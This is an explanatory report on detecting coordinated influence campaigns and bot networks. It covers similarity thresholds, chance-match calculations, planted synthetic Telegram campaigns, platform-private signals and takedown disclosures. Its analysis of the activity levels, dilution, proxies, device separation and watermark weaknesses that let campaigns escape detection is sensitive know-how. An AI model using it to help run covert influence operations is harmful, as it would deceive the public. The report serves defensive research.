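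To find coordinated accounts, researchers link posts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but no threshold by itself shows that two posts belong to the same campaign. A similarity of 0.8 may be common with one encoder and rare with another, and posts about the same topic are usually more similar than posts about unrelated things. It is more useful to compare a pair's similarity with that of posts on the same topic by people who have no connection. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) uses semantic similarity for the opposite purpose, to find posts by other people that resemble a given user's, so that its authorship test isn't too easy.

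Even a strict similarity threshold can produce many false links. Ten thousand posts about the toll make about 50 million pairs. If only 0.1% of unconnected pairs exceed the threshold, that creates about 50,000 false links, while twenty personas with one post each can add at most 190 real ones. This may be why similar text was the weakest of the five signals when Luceri and colleagues tested strict cut-offs.

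Narrative clustering saves analysts from judging each pair of posts. A program groups similar posts, and an analyst reads a few from each group to see what claim they share. The analyst can then check whether the accounts behind a claim also have similar creation dates, links or active hours. A cluster alone doesn't show whether a message is popular or someone is trying to make it look popular.

Qiu and colleagues found that different language models tend to express similar ideas in different words, and that comparing vectors alone can make the models seem more alike than they are. Unconnected people who ask different models for a comment on the toll may therefore get posts that end up in the same cluster. The study used 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure and layout. Combining some of these with meaning might separate posts written by one model under one set of instructions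 from posts that only share an opinion, though the study didn't test this on campaigns.

Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that promoted messages aligned with key figures and policies of the second Trump administration. The accounts used language models to produce slightly different versions of each message. Alethea calls this PromptPasta, after "copypasta", text that people copy and paste repeatedly. The variations corresponded to particular prompts given to the models, so each prompt produced a group of similar posts.

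Alethea sells its services to companies, and its public summary addresses their communications teams. The summary doesn't explain how Alethea found the accounts, how it established that a model wrote the posts, or how often the accounts posted. The case is reasonable evidence that operators reword messages with AI, but not of how well semantic methods detect this. It also provides little evidence about slow campaigns.

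### Refusals, leftover prompts and watermarks

An account that automatically posts a language model's output can be identified when it posts a refusal, such as "as an AI language model, I cannot...". Yang and Menczer used such messages in 2023 to find the fox8 botnet, a Twitter network of 1,140 cryptocurrency accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues later tested their classifier on this botnet, and Trokhymovych and colleagues used the same data for their test on real bots.

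Leftovers of this kind still occur, but rarely. When Trokhymovych and colleagues generated their imitations, about 0.2% of the samples contained traces of the prompt. At that rate, a persona that posts once a week would have about a 10% chance of publishing at least one in a year, and twenty such personas together would have about an 88% chance. Each slip would expose only the account that made it, and an operator who reads posts before publishing them would catch most of these slips. Investigators would also have to search for the telltale phrases before the account deletes the post.

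A watermark is the same kind of clue, added deliberately. Sadasivan and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues both describe the best-known design. Before choosing each word or word fragment, the model uses the preceding text to divide its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then favours the green list. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green choices.

Suppose half of all choices would be green by chance. About one in 290 human posts of 32 fragments would then have at least 24 green ones, which is far too often to accuse anyone from a single post on a platform with millions of users. Ten such posts from one account would have at least 240 green choices out of 320, which would almost never happen by chance.

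A watermark could thus solve the problem of short posts for any account with a modest history, but only if the operator's model has one. Sadasivan and colleagues note that all the major models would need watermarks, since operators could otherwise choose a model without one. The agents that US officials described to The New York Times already ran on open models, whose users can change how the models generate text. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that rewording weakens a watermark, and that people can imitate one to make human text look generated. Because a watermark identifies only the model, it would appear in an honest customer's posts as well as a campaign's. Only the company that runs the model can link posts to a user, by matching them to its own records.

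## How little activity is too little to detect?

Most methods for linking accounts look for things two accounts share, such as a link, a posting time or a claim. Genuine accounts also share these by chance. A campaign escapes these methods when its accounts engage in so little campaign activity, or mix it with so much else, that their matches look accidental. A calculation with round numbers gives a rough threshold.

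### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 10 items, such as links, in 30 days, and each share is a random pick from 1,000 equally popular items. Any two shares by different accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. A pair of accounts has 10 × 10 = 100 chances to match, so the average pair has 0.1 matches. But 10,000 accounts make almost 50 million pairs. The Poisson formula, which gives the probability of any number of rare coincidences from their average, implies that about 7,700 pairs will have three or more matches by chance.

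A campaign that runs 20 of these accounts has only 190 pairs of accounts. Even if every pair had three items in common, they would make up only about 2% of an investigator's list of such pairs. At four matches, chance produces about as many pairs as the campaign. The number of chance pairs falls to about four only at five matches out of ten.

Timing makes coordination much easier to detect. Two shares at random moments in the 30 days fall within an hour of each other about once in 360 cases, so very few pairs of accounts would do this twice. The table shows how many pairs would match by chance.

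| Matches that count | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in the 30 days | 234,000 | 7,700 | 190 | 4 |
| Within a day of each other | 1,070 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Within an hour of each other | 2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

A campaign whose accounts share the same items within the same hour would stand out after two matches. A slow campaign whose accounts share the same article on different days would have no such matches. Investigators can widen the time window to catch these slower matches, but Panayiotou and colleagues found on real campaigns that wider windows also link more genuine users.

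The calculation assumes that people choose independently, but neighbours, colleagues and supporters of the same party share many of the same things, so there would be more accidental matches than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that all items are equally popular, which lowers the count further. If 100 of the 1,000 items attracted half of all shares, the average pair would have 0.28 matches, and roughly 100,000 pairs would have three or more.

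Random timing is the least realistic assumption, because people mostly share news when it is new. If everyone who shared an item did so on the day it appeared, about 1,700 pairs would match twice within an hour, instead of two pairs. However, the calculation overstates chance matches in another way, by letting an account pick the same item twice. If each account's ten items were all different, about 4,200 pairs would have three or more in common and probably none would have five. Overall, the calculation still makes coordination look easier to detect than it is.

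Quiet accounts also produce fewer accidental matches. If each of the 10,000 accounts shared only three different items, about 900 pairs would have two in common, and probably no pair would have all three. A campaign could therefore be visible even at three shares per account, if its accounts shared only the campaign's items. A persona that mixes one campaign item with nine ordinary ones is much harder to find, although it is more active.

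### Searching among ten million accounts

Detection depends as much on the size of the platform as on the activity of its accounts. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million accounts belong to campaigns, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts. It flags 900 campaign accounts and about 100,000 genuine ones, so about one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to a campaign.

For half of the flagged accounts to belong to campaigns, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 genuine accounts. A test with a few hundred genuine accounts can't measure a rate that low, so a good result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work across a platform.

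Campaign posts are rare even on the topics they target. Smith and colleagues cite Twitter's estimate that content from accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency made up about 0.74% of tweets about the 2016 US election. They also discuss an earlier study that tested detection with one campaign account for every two to 25 genuine ones.

A stricter detector flags fewer genuine accounts but misses more of the campaign. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained classifiers on Twitter data and used them to look for Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit. One version used only the daily and weekly schedule of each account's activity, and its AUC was 0.86 or 0.91, depending on the type of classifier. At a cutoff that flagged 5% of genuine Reddit accounts, it caught 49% or 74% of the agency's accounts. At a cutoff that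 flagged 1%, it caught 9% or 47%.

The cutoff also had to suit the platform. One that Tian and Rizoiu chose on Reddit flagged 99% of genuine accounts on Twitter. Posting volume was even less reliable, because the agency's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit. A detector that treated heavy posting as suspicious had an AUC of only 0.125 on Reddit.

The usual remedy is to narrow the search first. If investigators searched only 100,000 accounts that discuss one topic, and all 1,000 campaign accounts were among them, the same detector would flag 900 campaign accounts and 990 genuine ones. Precision would rise from about 1% to 48%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly recommends that systems screening for deceptive calls run checks only at important moments, such as before a large money transfer, when attacks are a larger share of the cases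 checked.

Narrowing the search to one topic requires a reason to choose that topic, and it would miss most of the accounts in a campaign spread thinly over many topics.

### Pooling over accounts

One weak match between two accounts proves nothing, but investigators can combine many weak matches, most simply by looking for groups instead of pairs. In the first calculation, chance produces thousands of pairs that share three items, but only about ten groups of three accounts that all share the same three items, and almost certainly no group of four. A campaign of 20 accounts that all shared the same three items would be obvious.

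Detection is harder on real platforms because genuine groups also share the same things. But the calculation shows that a larger number of accounts can partly make up for low activity per account.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated how strong the evidence must be to detect a group of a given size. They first test each pair of accounts that acted on the same item. The test compares the time between the two actions with what random timing would produce, and gives a *p*-value. The pair's score is −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. The average score of the campaign's pairs is the signal strength, *μ*.

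For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, they derive two thresholds:

- Detection is impossible if *μ* is below √(2 ln(*n* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*k* − 1)).
- Detection is easy if *μ* is above √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1).

Detection is "impossible" if the chances of a false alarm and of missing the campaign add up to at least 34% for any test, and "easy" if a fast algorithm can tell that a group is present. For 20 accounts among 10,000, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.3. Detection becomes possible when a typical pair of campaign accounts has a *p*-value of about 0.16, and easy at about 0.002, compared with 0.37 for a typical pair of independent accounts.

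Between the thresholds, the data may contain enough evidence to detect a campaign, but finding it may be impractical. The most reliable test would compare every possible group of 20 accounts, and 10,000 accounts contain about 4 × 10⁶¹ such groups.

The second formula also shows how much narrowing a search helps. For the same 20 accounts, the easy threshold would be about 166 on a platform of ten million accounts and about 1.1 in a shortlist of 400. At 166, the typical *p*-value would be below 10⁻⁷⁰. Evidence that would be worthless across the whole platform can therefore become useful once a lead narrows the search to 400 accounts.

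These figures overstate the difficulty of detecting quiet accounts in one respect. The formulas assume that every pair of accounts has at least one item to compare, but most pairs of quiet accounts have none, which leaves less noise. If only a tenth of pairs had something in common, the easy threshold for 20 accounts among 10,000 would fall from 5.3 to about 1.7. However, the scores measure synchrony, so personas that share the same articles days apart, in no particular rhythm, would score close to zero however many they shared.

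### Pooling over signals

Combining different kinds of evidence should lower the thresholds further. Iannucci and colleagues show that if a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* independent ways, such as through hashtags, links and replies, combining the evidence divides both thresholds by √*M*. With seven kinds of evidence, the easy threshold of 5.3 would fall to 2.0.

Their data from 26 real operations showed a much smaller gain. The average pair had something in common in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action. Different parts of an operation also did different things, so combining the evidence diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Every operation that was easy to detect from the combined evidence was already easy to detect from one kind alone. Silva and colleagues' rankings also improved only modestly when they multiplied *p*-values instead of taking the lowest.

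A similar calculation applies to the search among ten million accounts. If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the 100,900 accounts that the first had flagged, and made its mistakes independently, about 810 campaign accounts and 1,000 genuine ones would remain. A third independent detector would leave about 729 campaign accounts and 10 genuine ones. But mistakes are rarely independent, since genuine activists who share the same links also tend to post at the same events. If the second detector repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 20,000 genuine accounts would remain.

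Iannucci and colleagues also warn against treating a tight cluster as evidence in itself. In one version of their test, 51 networks fell below the threshold at which detection is possible. One of their search methods still found a cluster significantly denser than chance in 47 of them. These clusters consisted largely of genuine accounts, and only 15 contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would have.

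Their results also depended heavily on how they modelled chance. The share of networks in the easy category ranged from 36% to 84% across four null models. The crudest models, which treated daily routines and reactions to news as suspicious, recovered the labelled operations best. The researchers suspect this is partly because of how others had collected the data and partly because platforms had caught only operations that didn't blend in. Their results may therefore be of little use for judging campaigns that imitate ordinary timing.

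### Pooling over months

Observing accounts for longer can make up for low activity if the personas persist. Suppose the accounts in the first calculation choose from 1,000 new items every month, and the campaign's 20 accounts have just one item in common each month. After one month, almost five million pairs would have at least one match by chance. After six months, about 1,900 pairs would have six or more by chance. After a year, the campaign's pairs would each have at least 12 matches, and probably no other pair would have that many by chance.

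Pooling a year of activity can therefore expose a campaign that was undetectable in any single month, provided the accounts stay in use and the platform or researcher has kept the records. If the operator replaces the accounts every few months, investigators have to start over with each new set. Secondary Infektion's single-use accounts never built up any history to pool.

Some evidence appears only when researchers combine many months of data, as in Tian and Rizoiu's study of 23 Telegram channels that drew on the same sources, mostly connected with Iranian outlets. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and can forward each other's posts. Individually, the channels looked unremarkable, and a classifier trained on Twitter campaigns flagged 43.5% of them, against 67% of a comparison group with verification badges.

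The researchers then divided 47 weeks into ten-minute slots and counted how often two of the 23 channels published original posts in the same slot. The median pair did so 1.35 times as often as their weekly routines would predict. When one of the 23 channels was paired with a random outside channel, the figure was 1.21.

Nobody knows whether these channels were part of a covert campaign. News outlets that watch each other also publish the same stories within minutes, and a group of channels advertising cryptocurrency was just as synchronised. The channels also posted often, with an average of more than 6,000 posts per channel across the whole collection in 2024. Twenty personas posting once a week at random would produce only about ten such coincidences a year among all their pairs. A 35% excess would raise that to 13, which is well within ordinary variation.

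### When a few actions are enough

Some tests have identified campaign accounts from very little activity, using evidence other than matches between accounts. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. They trained classifiers on the sequence of each user's actions, such as starting a thread, commenting or waiting for a reply, without using the text.

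With only the first three actions per account, the simplest behavioural classifier reached a macro-F1 of 91%, against 74% for one that analysed the text. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, so a high score on the much larger group, which is easy to get, can hide a weaker one on the smaller. If the test data kept the full imbalance between the groups, F1 would have been close to 100% for ordinary users and, for the agency's accounts, about 49% from text and 83% from behaviour, which would still be very good for three actions.

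The explanation seems to be that the agency's accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, a habit visible almost immediately, whereas new users typically began by replying to others. But 18 of the 99 accounts behaved more like ordinary users, and a persona that joined existing discussions from the start wouldn't have shown this habit. The classifiers were also trained on accounts from the same operation as those they had to find.

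The time between actions matters as well as their number. About a quarter of the actions by the agency's accounts came within a minute of the previous one, twice the share among ordinary users. The test therefore shows that a short history can be enough to detect accounts that act quickly and distinctively, but it doesn't cover slow ones.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested bot detection on 730 accounts, divided into quarters by number of posts. In the least active quarter, a classifier based on behaviour had an AUC of 0.96 and one based on content had 0.78. Both did best in the third quarter, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.91. Nearly half of the least active accounts were bots, a much higher share than on a real platform, and detecting an automated account is a different task from linking twenty human-looking ones.

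Many tests, including Silva and colleagues', leave out the quietest accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) used the same collection of operations, dropped accounts with fewer than ten tweets, and kept only tweets with an item that had been used by at least two users and at least ten times in total. Such tests can't measure how often a method misses quiet accounts.

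### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

Because platforms can label only the campaigns they catch, some researchers insert an artificial campaign into real data and check whether detectors find it. They know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign and can vary its behaviour.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detection using artificial campaigns and 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts from March to August 2025. Each campaign had five, ten or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about current news as cover. In most tests it also published four posts a day that promoted the campaign's message. A language model wrote all the campaign posts, and none appeared on Telegram.

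The researchers varied whether the channels copied a message, reworded it, translated it or restated it in each channel's own voice. They also varied whether the channels posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, and whether the posts carried a link. Some messages named an invented organisation, while others were vague rumours, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor would open. They tested 20 combinations, generating each campaign three times and averaging the results.

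They tested five detectors. The first looked for identical text, the second for the same link shared within an hour, and the third for posts in the same two-minute slots. The fourth compared wording, and the fifth compared meaning with a text encoder that can match English with Russian. The table gives each detector's AUC for campaigns of ten channels, and the last column gives the fifth detector's average precision.

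| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Same time | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Average precision (meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together, with a link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague message | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
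| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Each channel's own voice, spread out, vague message | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The first three detectors each worked well when the campaign left the evidence they measure, and otherwise did no better than guessing. Comparing wording was more robust, but its AUC fell to 0.63 for a reworded campaign of only five channels. Comparing meaning found every campaign that published four campaign posts a day, with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

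At one campaign post a day, the comparison of meaning still ranked most campaign channels above most genuine ones, but not at the top. The ten most suspicious channels included one from the reworded campaign on average, and usually none from the campaign written in each channel's own voice. The detector still did better than guessing, which would have given an average precision of about 0.05.

The drop makes sense given how the detector scored channels. For each pair of channels, it divided the number of similar posts by the typical number of posts per channel. A channel's score was the sum of its five highest pair values. If every campaign post matched its counterparts in the other channels and nothing else matched, a channel with four campaign posts among 14 a day would score 5 × 4 ÷ 14 = 1.43. With one campaign post among 11, it would score 0.45. In one calm week, the median real channel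 scored 0.14 and a tenth scored above 0.44, so channels in the quiet campaign would have scored close to the cutoff for that top tenth.

The test therefore mostly measures the effect of dilution. The quiet campaign's channels still posted 11 times a day, and each published 14 campaign posts in two weeks. A persona posting weekly would have published only two posts in that time. If both were campaign messages, its score could be as high as 5, but that score would be based on just two posts, and a genuine channel that relayed two news agency stories in the same period might score just as high.

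### Which genuine channels the detectors flagged

To compare false alarms, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cutoff to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the genuine channels it also flagged. For campaigns with four campaign posts a day, the detector that compares meaning flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels. For the quiet campaign written in each channel's own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or about four genuine channels for every campaign channel it caught.

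The rate of false alarms varied widely between types of channel. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording made different mistakes, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

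Some of these groups are small (the Israeli group had only eight channels), so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still plausible, because the channels most at risk relayed the same news agencies or official outlets and therefore resembled each other. Openly relaying a government's messages is different from running a covert campaign. A platform that lowered its cutoff to catch quiet campaigns would investigate some political communities much more than others, and could mistake that imbalance for evidence about where campaigns are.

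### What the test leaves open

Each campaign ran for two weeks, which is very short for a slow campaign. A longer window would provide more matches and reduce the influence of chance, but it wouldn't by itself raise the score, which is relative to the number of posts. Channels that relay the same agencies would also keep resembling each other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that longer windows may give different results.

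The campaign channels were also new, while real operators often use aged accounts. This probably made little difference to the scores, because none of the five detectors used account age.

The researchers used only fictional narratives, to avoid producing disinformation about real people. They argue that this doesn't weaken the test, because the detectors measure how channels coordinate, not whether their claims are true. This argument is only partly convincing, because an invented claim has no genuine supporters, so every close match on it comes from the campaign. A real campaign usually promotes claims that many people already believe, and those people's posts would match too. The vague rumours are closer to this situation, but the researchers tried the slower rate only with them, so the results don't show whether a named story at one post a day would have been easier to find.

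The setting also favours the detectors because campaign channels make up about 5% of the total (ten of at most 205), many times their share on a typical platform. If the detector flagged the same 16.6% of 10,000 genuine channels, an analyst would have about 1,660 false alarms to check for every eight campaign channels found.

### An artificial crowd

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of the Telegram community, in which a language model played 100 of the channels. Each simulated channel had the description, posting rhythm and sample posts of a real one. Posts from 20 real official and state-media channels supplied the simulation with news. The simulation followed real attention to the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, and reacted to the June war without being instructed to.

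Every detector failed on the campaigns placed in the simulation. The detector that compares meaning had perfectly identified the same kind of reworded campaign in the real data, but its AUC in the simulation was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the other channels.

One reason was that the campaign channels published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. More importantly, the simulated channels were far too alike. With no campaign present, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. One model had written all their posts in response to the same news, so the whole community looked like a coordinated network.

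When some of the simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 channels began publishing its claims in their own words within a day. The detectors then mistook several of these channels for members of the campaign. If real people also repeat a campaign's claims this way, a successful campaign would be harder to separate from its audience than an unsuccessful one.

The simulation probably exaggerates how uniform real users of AI would be, because a single model played every channel, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that different companies' models remain distinct. But the result also matters for other tests of this kind. Mannocci and colleagues list several, including a simulation of Reddit with many artificial users and experiments in which language models play both ordinary people and coordinated accounts. Such tests will make detectors look worse than they are if the artificial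 crowd is more uniform than a real one, and better than they are if it is more varied, for instance because the researchers gave each simulated person unrelated interests.

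## What can platforms see that outside researchers cannot?

Most of the tests described so far used public activity, so they had little data on personas that rarely post. The platform hosting a persona has much more. Even for an account that never posts, it has information about the device used to sign up, an email address or phone number, and a record of every login. A persona that posts once a week but logs in once a day to read its feed produces 52 posts and 365 logins a year.

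DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls analysing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. Her team couldn't see the IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts that the platform companies had. But it could follow a campaign across several platforms, while each company saw only its own platform.

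### The records behind an account

Each kind of record can link accounts that never share a link, a schedule or an opinion in public. Each also links ordinary people.

| Record | How it links accounts | Ordinary users who share it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | One phone or computer logs in to several accounts | Families, libraries, buyers of second-hand phones | Some operators separate their devices |
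| Network (IP) address | Accounts connect to the internet from the same address | Households, offices, customers of one mobile network or privacy service | Proxy servers hide the real address |
| Phone number or email | Accounts register with the same details, or with details from one batch | Relatives who share a number, people with a recycled number | Details can differ for every account |
| Recovery details | Several accounts send password resets to one place | Someone who set up accounts for older relatives | Often missing or out of date |
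| Payments | One card pays for several accounts' advertisements | Companies and advertising agencies | Most personas never buy anything |
| Page administrators | The same accounts manage several Pages | Marketing agencies, club volunteers | Covers only campaigns with Pages or groups |
| Login sessions | Someone repeatedly leaves one account and opens another in the same browser | People with a private and a work account | Separate browsers or devices break the chain |
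| Signs of a sale | An account's device, location and recovery details all change together | People who emigrate, victims of hacking | The earlier history is genuine |

How many accounts share a record, such as a device, matters more than whether any do. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to campaigns, and 5% of genuine accounts share a device with at least one other, as couples and siblings do. A list of every account on a shared device would contain about 500,000 genuine accounts, and campaign accounts would make up at most 0.2% of it.

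If the list is limited to accounts on devices with 20 or more accounts, and one genuine account in 100,000 is on such a device, it would contain 100 genuine accounts. If all the campaigns' operators had run their personas from such devices, about 91% of the list would belong to campaigns.

Some operators run many accounts from a few devices. Meta removed a fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of the accounts. Payments can also look odd. One Russian network invented a think tank supposedly based in Israel and paid for its advertisements in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

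Other operators are more careful. An Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan used separate operators and devices for each of its media brands, connected through proxies, and kept accounts in reserve. A Russian network registered its personas with phone numbers from the places where they supposedly lived. Meta still traced the networks to Iran and Russia, but it didn't explain which evidence these precautions had failed to hide.

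A proxy weakens the evidence from network addresses without always removing it. Suppose two personas each log in once a week through a service that assigns one of 1,000 addresses at random. Over a year, they have 52 × 52 = 2,704 pairs of logins, so they will match on an address about 2.7 times. Two personas with unrelated home connections would never match. But two honest customers of the service who log in equally often would also match about 2.7 times, so the matches are evidence of a shared service, not a shared operator.

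Registration records can expose an account before it has posted. According to Meta, dormant accounts lack the behavioural signals that conventional classifiers need. The company found the 575,000 dormant accounts made in Pakistan partly through their names. A program had apparently assembled these from Hindi characters without regard for the language, and at least one couldn't be pronounced. The accounts also differed at registration from those people normally create, and their makers had opened them in bursts.

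Such clues come from mass production, so they would help less against twenty accounts acquired one at a time. Meta believes that some profiles in a network run from France and Spain came from account farms, and found that another network used compromised accounts that had belonged to real people. A platform can look for when such an account changed hands, but that may have happened years before anyone suspects the account.

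### From one lead to a network

Private records are most useful when investigators already have one account to start from. Suppose a journalist tells a platform that a persona is fake. In the past month, 30,000 accounts used the same mobile-network IP address as the persona, 40 used the same office IP address, and six used the same phone.

The investigator begins with the six accounts linked to the phone. Two belong to the phone's previous owner, so they are ruled out. The other four manage a Page together with three more accounts, one of which bought an advertisement with a card that two further accounts have used. The investigator now has ten suspect accounts, including the original persona. If five of them are also among the 40 accounts at the office address, the other 35 become worth checking, although the address alone would have been poor evidence.

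With a shortlist this small, investigators can also use public evidence that was too weak for a search of the whole platform. They can compare creation dates, topics and writing, even if each persona has posted only a few times.

Errors build up as an investigator follows links from one account to the next. If each link is right 95% of the time, an account reached through four links has only about an 81% chance of belonging to the campaign. One wrong link through a marketing agency's administrator could bring in all of the agency's clients. Investigators can reduce this risk by requiring a second, independent link before they add an account.

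Platforms often get their initial lead from outside. Meta found the network behind the invented Israeli think tank after reviewing information from OpenAI, which had its own records of the operators. The network had 24 accounts and Pages with about 400 followers in total, so few users could have reported it. In another case, a US centre that coordinates work on fraud against older people sent Meta some email addresses, which led to more than 2,000 accounts. That was a fraud network, but the method would be the same for an influence operation.

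A team may also leave accounts online after identifying them. According to Meta's *Security* page, the company removes each network as a whole to make it harder for the operators to return. If investigators removed only three of twenty personas, the operator would learn that something had exposed them and could drop whatever habit linked the other seventeen. The Zurich researchers, for example, finished their study despite Reddit's removals.

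Waiting lets the personas keep posting, which is hardest to justify before a vote. Meta removed a Russian network that was targeting Hungary ahead of that country's 2026 election. Meta also keeps looking for accounts connected to networks it has already removed, because campaigns can return. The Doppelganger campaign went quiet on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary.

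After one platform exposes a network, the network's accounts on other platforms may remain. In 2023, Meta named 90 X accounts connected with Chinese, Russian and Iranian networks it had investigated. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* follows the Chinese and Russian networks on X before and after Meta exposed them.

### Automating the search for linked channels

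Google has described a system that automates part of this work. The system, presented by Mathur, Liu and colleagues in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, is designed to find groups of video channels that publish mass-produced AI content, such as scams and stories read by artificial voices.

The system first groups accounts that the same person or script probably controls, using private signals such as the timing of their actions and patterns in how they use Google's APIs. A separate classifier looks for similar AI-generated content. The system treats a group as potentially malicious only if it finds both strong links between the accounts and similar AI-generated content.

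One language model condenses each channel's video frames, sound, transcripts and upload speed into a short text, and a second classifies the channel from that text. Clear cases go straight to enforcement or approval, and people review the rest. Google can retrain a small part of the model when a new video generator appears, which needs far fewer labelled examples than training a classifier from scratch.

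The classifier's results varied by type of content:

| Content | Decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| AI-generated sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| AI-generated sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shocking or gory videos that endanger children | Approval | 72% | 95% |

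The last row means that 28% of the material the classifier approved in that category should not have passed. Google sets a high bar for automatic removal to protect legitimate creators who use AI, so it misses more violations.

Mathur and colleagues report that Google reversed under 1% of the system's decisions. This is limited evidence that the decisions were correct, because a reversal requires someone to notice and correct the mistake, and an owner who has lost a minor channel may never complain. Mathur and colleagues describe their results as test data, but a summary under the same title by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describes a system already in use on a major video platform. It reports that the system removed about 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels in six months.

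Those figures average 2.6 channels per group, so private signals can apparently link two or three accounts at a time. Methods based on public co-actions would struggle with groups that small. But the target was spam, and the features include how soon a channel first uploads and how fast it publishes. A persona that uploads at a human pace would not show these signs, though its account's links to others could remain.

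### Who still reports takedowns

Meta published a threat report every quarter until May 2025 and announced a change of format that August. Its list of reports shows the next ones in December 2025 and March 2026, by then described as semiannual. The following report, published in August 2026, mostly covers action in the first half of 2026, although its title refers to the second half.

Meta discloses more than any other large platform. For each network, it reports the number of accounts and followers, advertising spending, country of origin and main tactics. It also publishes technical indicators, such as web domains, for other investigators. It says much less about detection. Meta explains how it found only four of the nine networks described as "other case studies" in August 2026. It found one through the tip from OpenAI and credits the other three to its own investigations, without saying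 what prompted them.

Google's quarterly *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) describes each campaign in a sentence or two, giving the number of channels, the language and the political slant. The largest entry covers 5,090 YouTube channels linked to China that Google closed in May. Several entries cover a single channel. Nobody could establish coordination from one channel's public posts, so Google presumably had evidence linking each of these channels to something else, but it doesn't say what. Google names no channels and describes no methods in the bulletin, though it credits the Digital Forensic Research Lab with two leads and Meta with one.

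TikTok has reported where campaigns came from and how many followers they had. In May 2024, a TikTok spokesperson said it could publish takedown reports closer to the time of removal instead of waiting for a quarterly release (The Boston Globe, 2024). NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that tested platforms with bought engagement, found that TikTok was the only platform to publish detailed information on covert influence operations during its study.

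Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center issued several reports on foreign campaigns across the internet before the 2024 US election. The reports aren't a regular record of accounts that Microsoft removed from its own services.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that data centres strained the electricity grid and raised household bills. DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years.

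X published screenshots of some posts but did not name the accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, the audience or what the other 199,800 accounts had done.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked what he could using a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026). He searched for an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and he identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He called the episode a "non-story".

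The 59 accounts are under a third of the 200 and 0.03% of the farm. They support X's description of the data-centre posts, but X is still the only source for the figure of 200,000. The link to China has some outside support, since Linvill found that some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, cautioned that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

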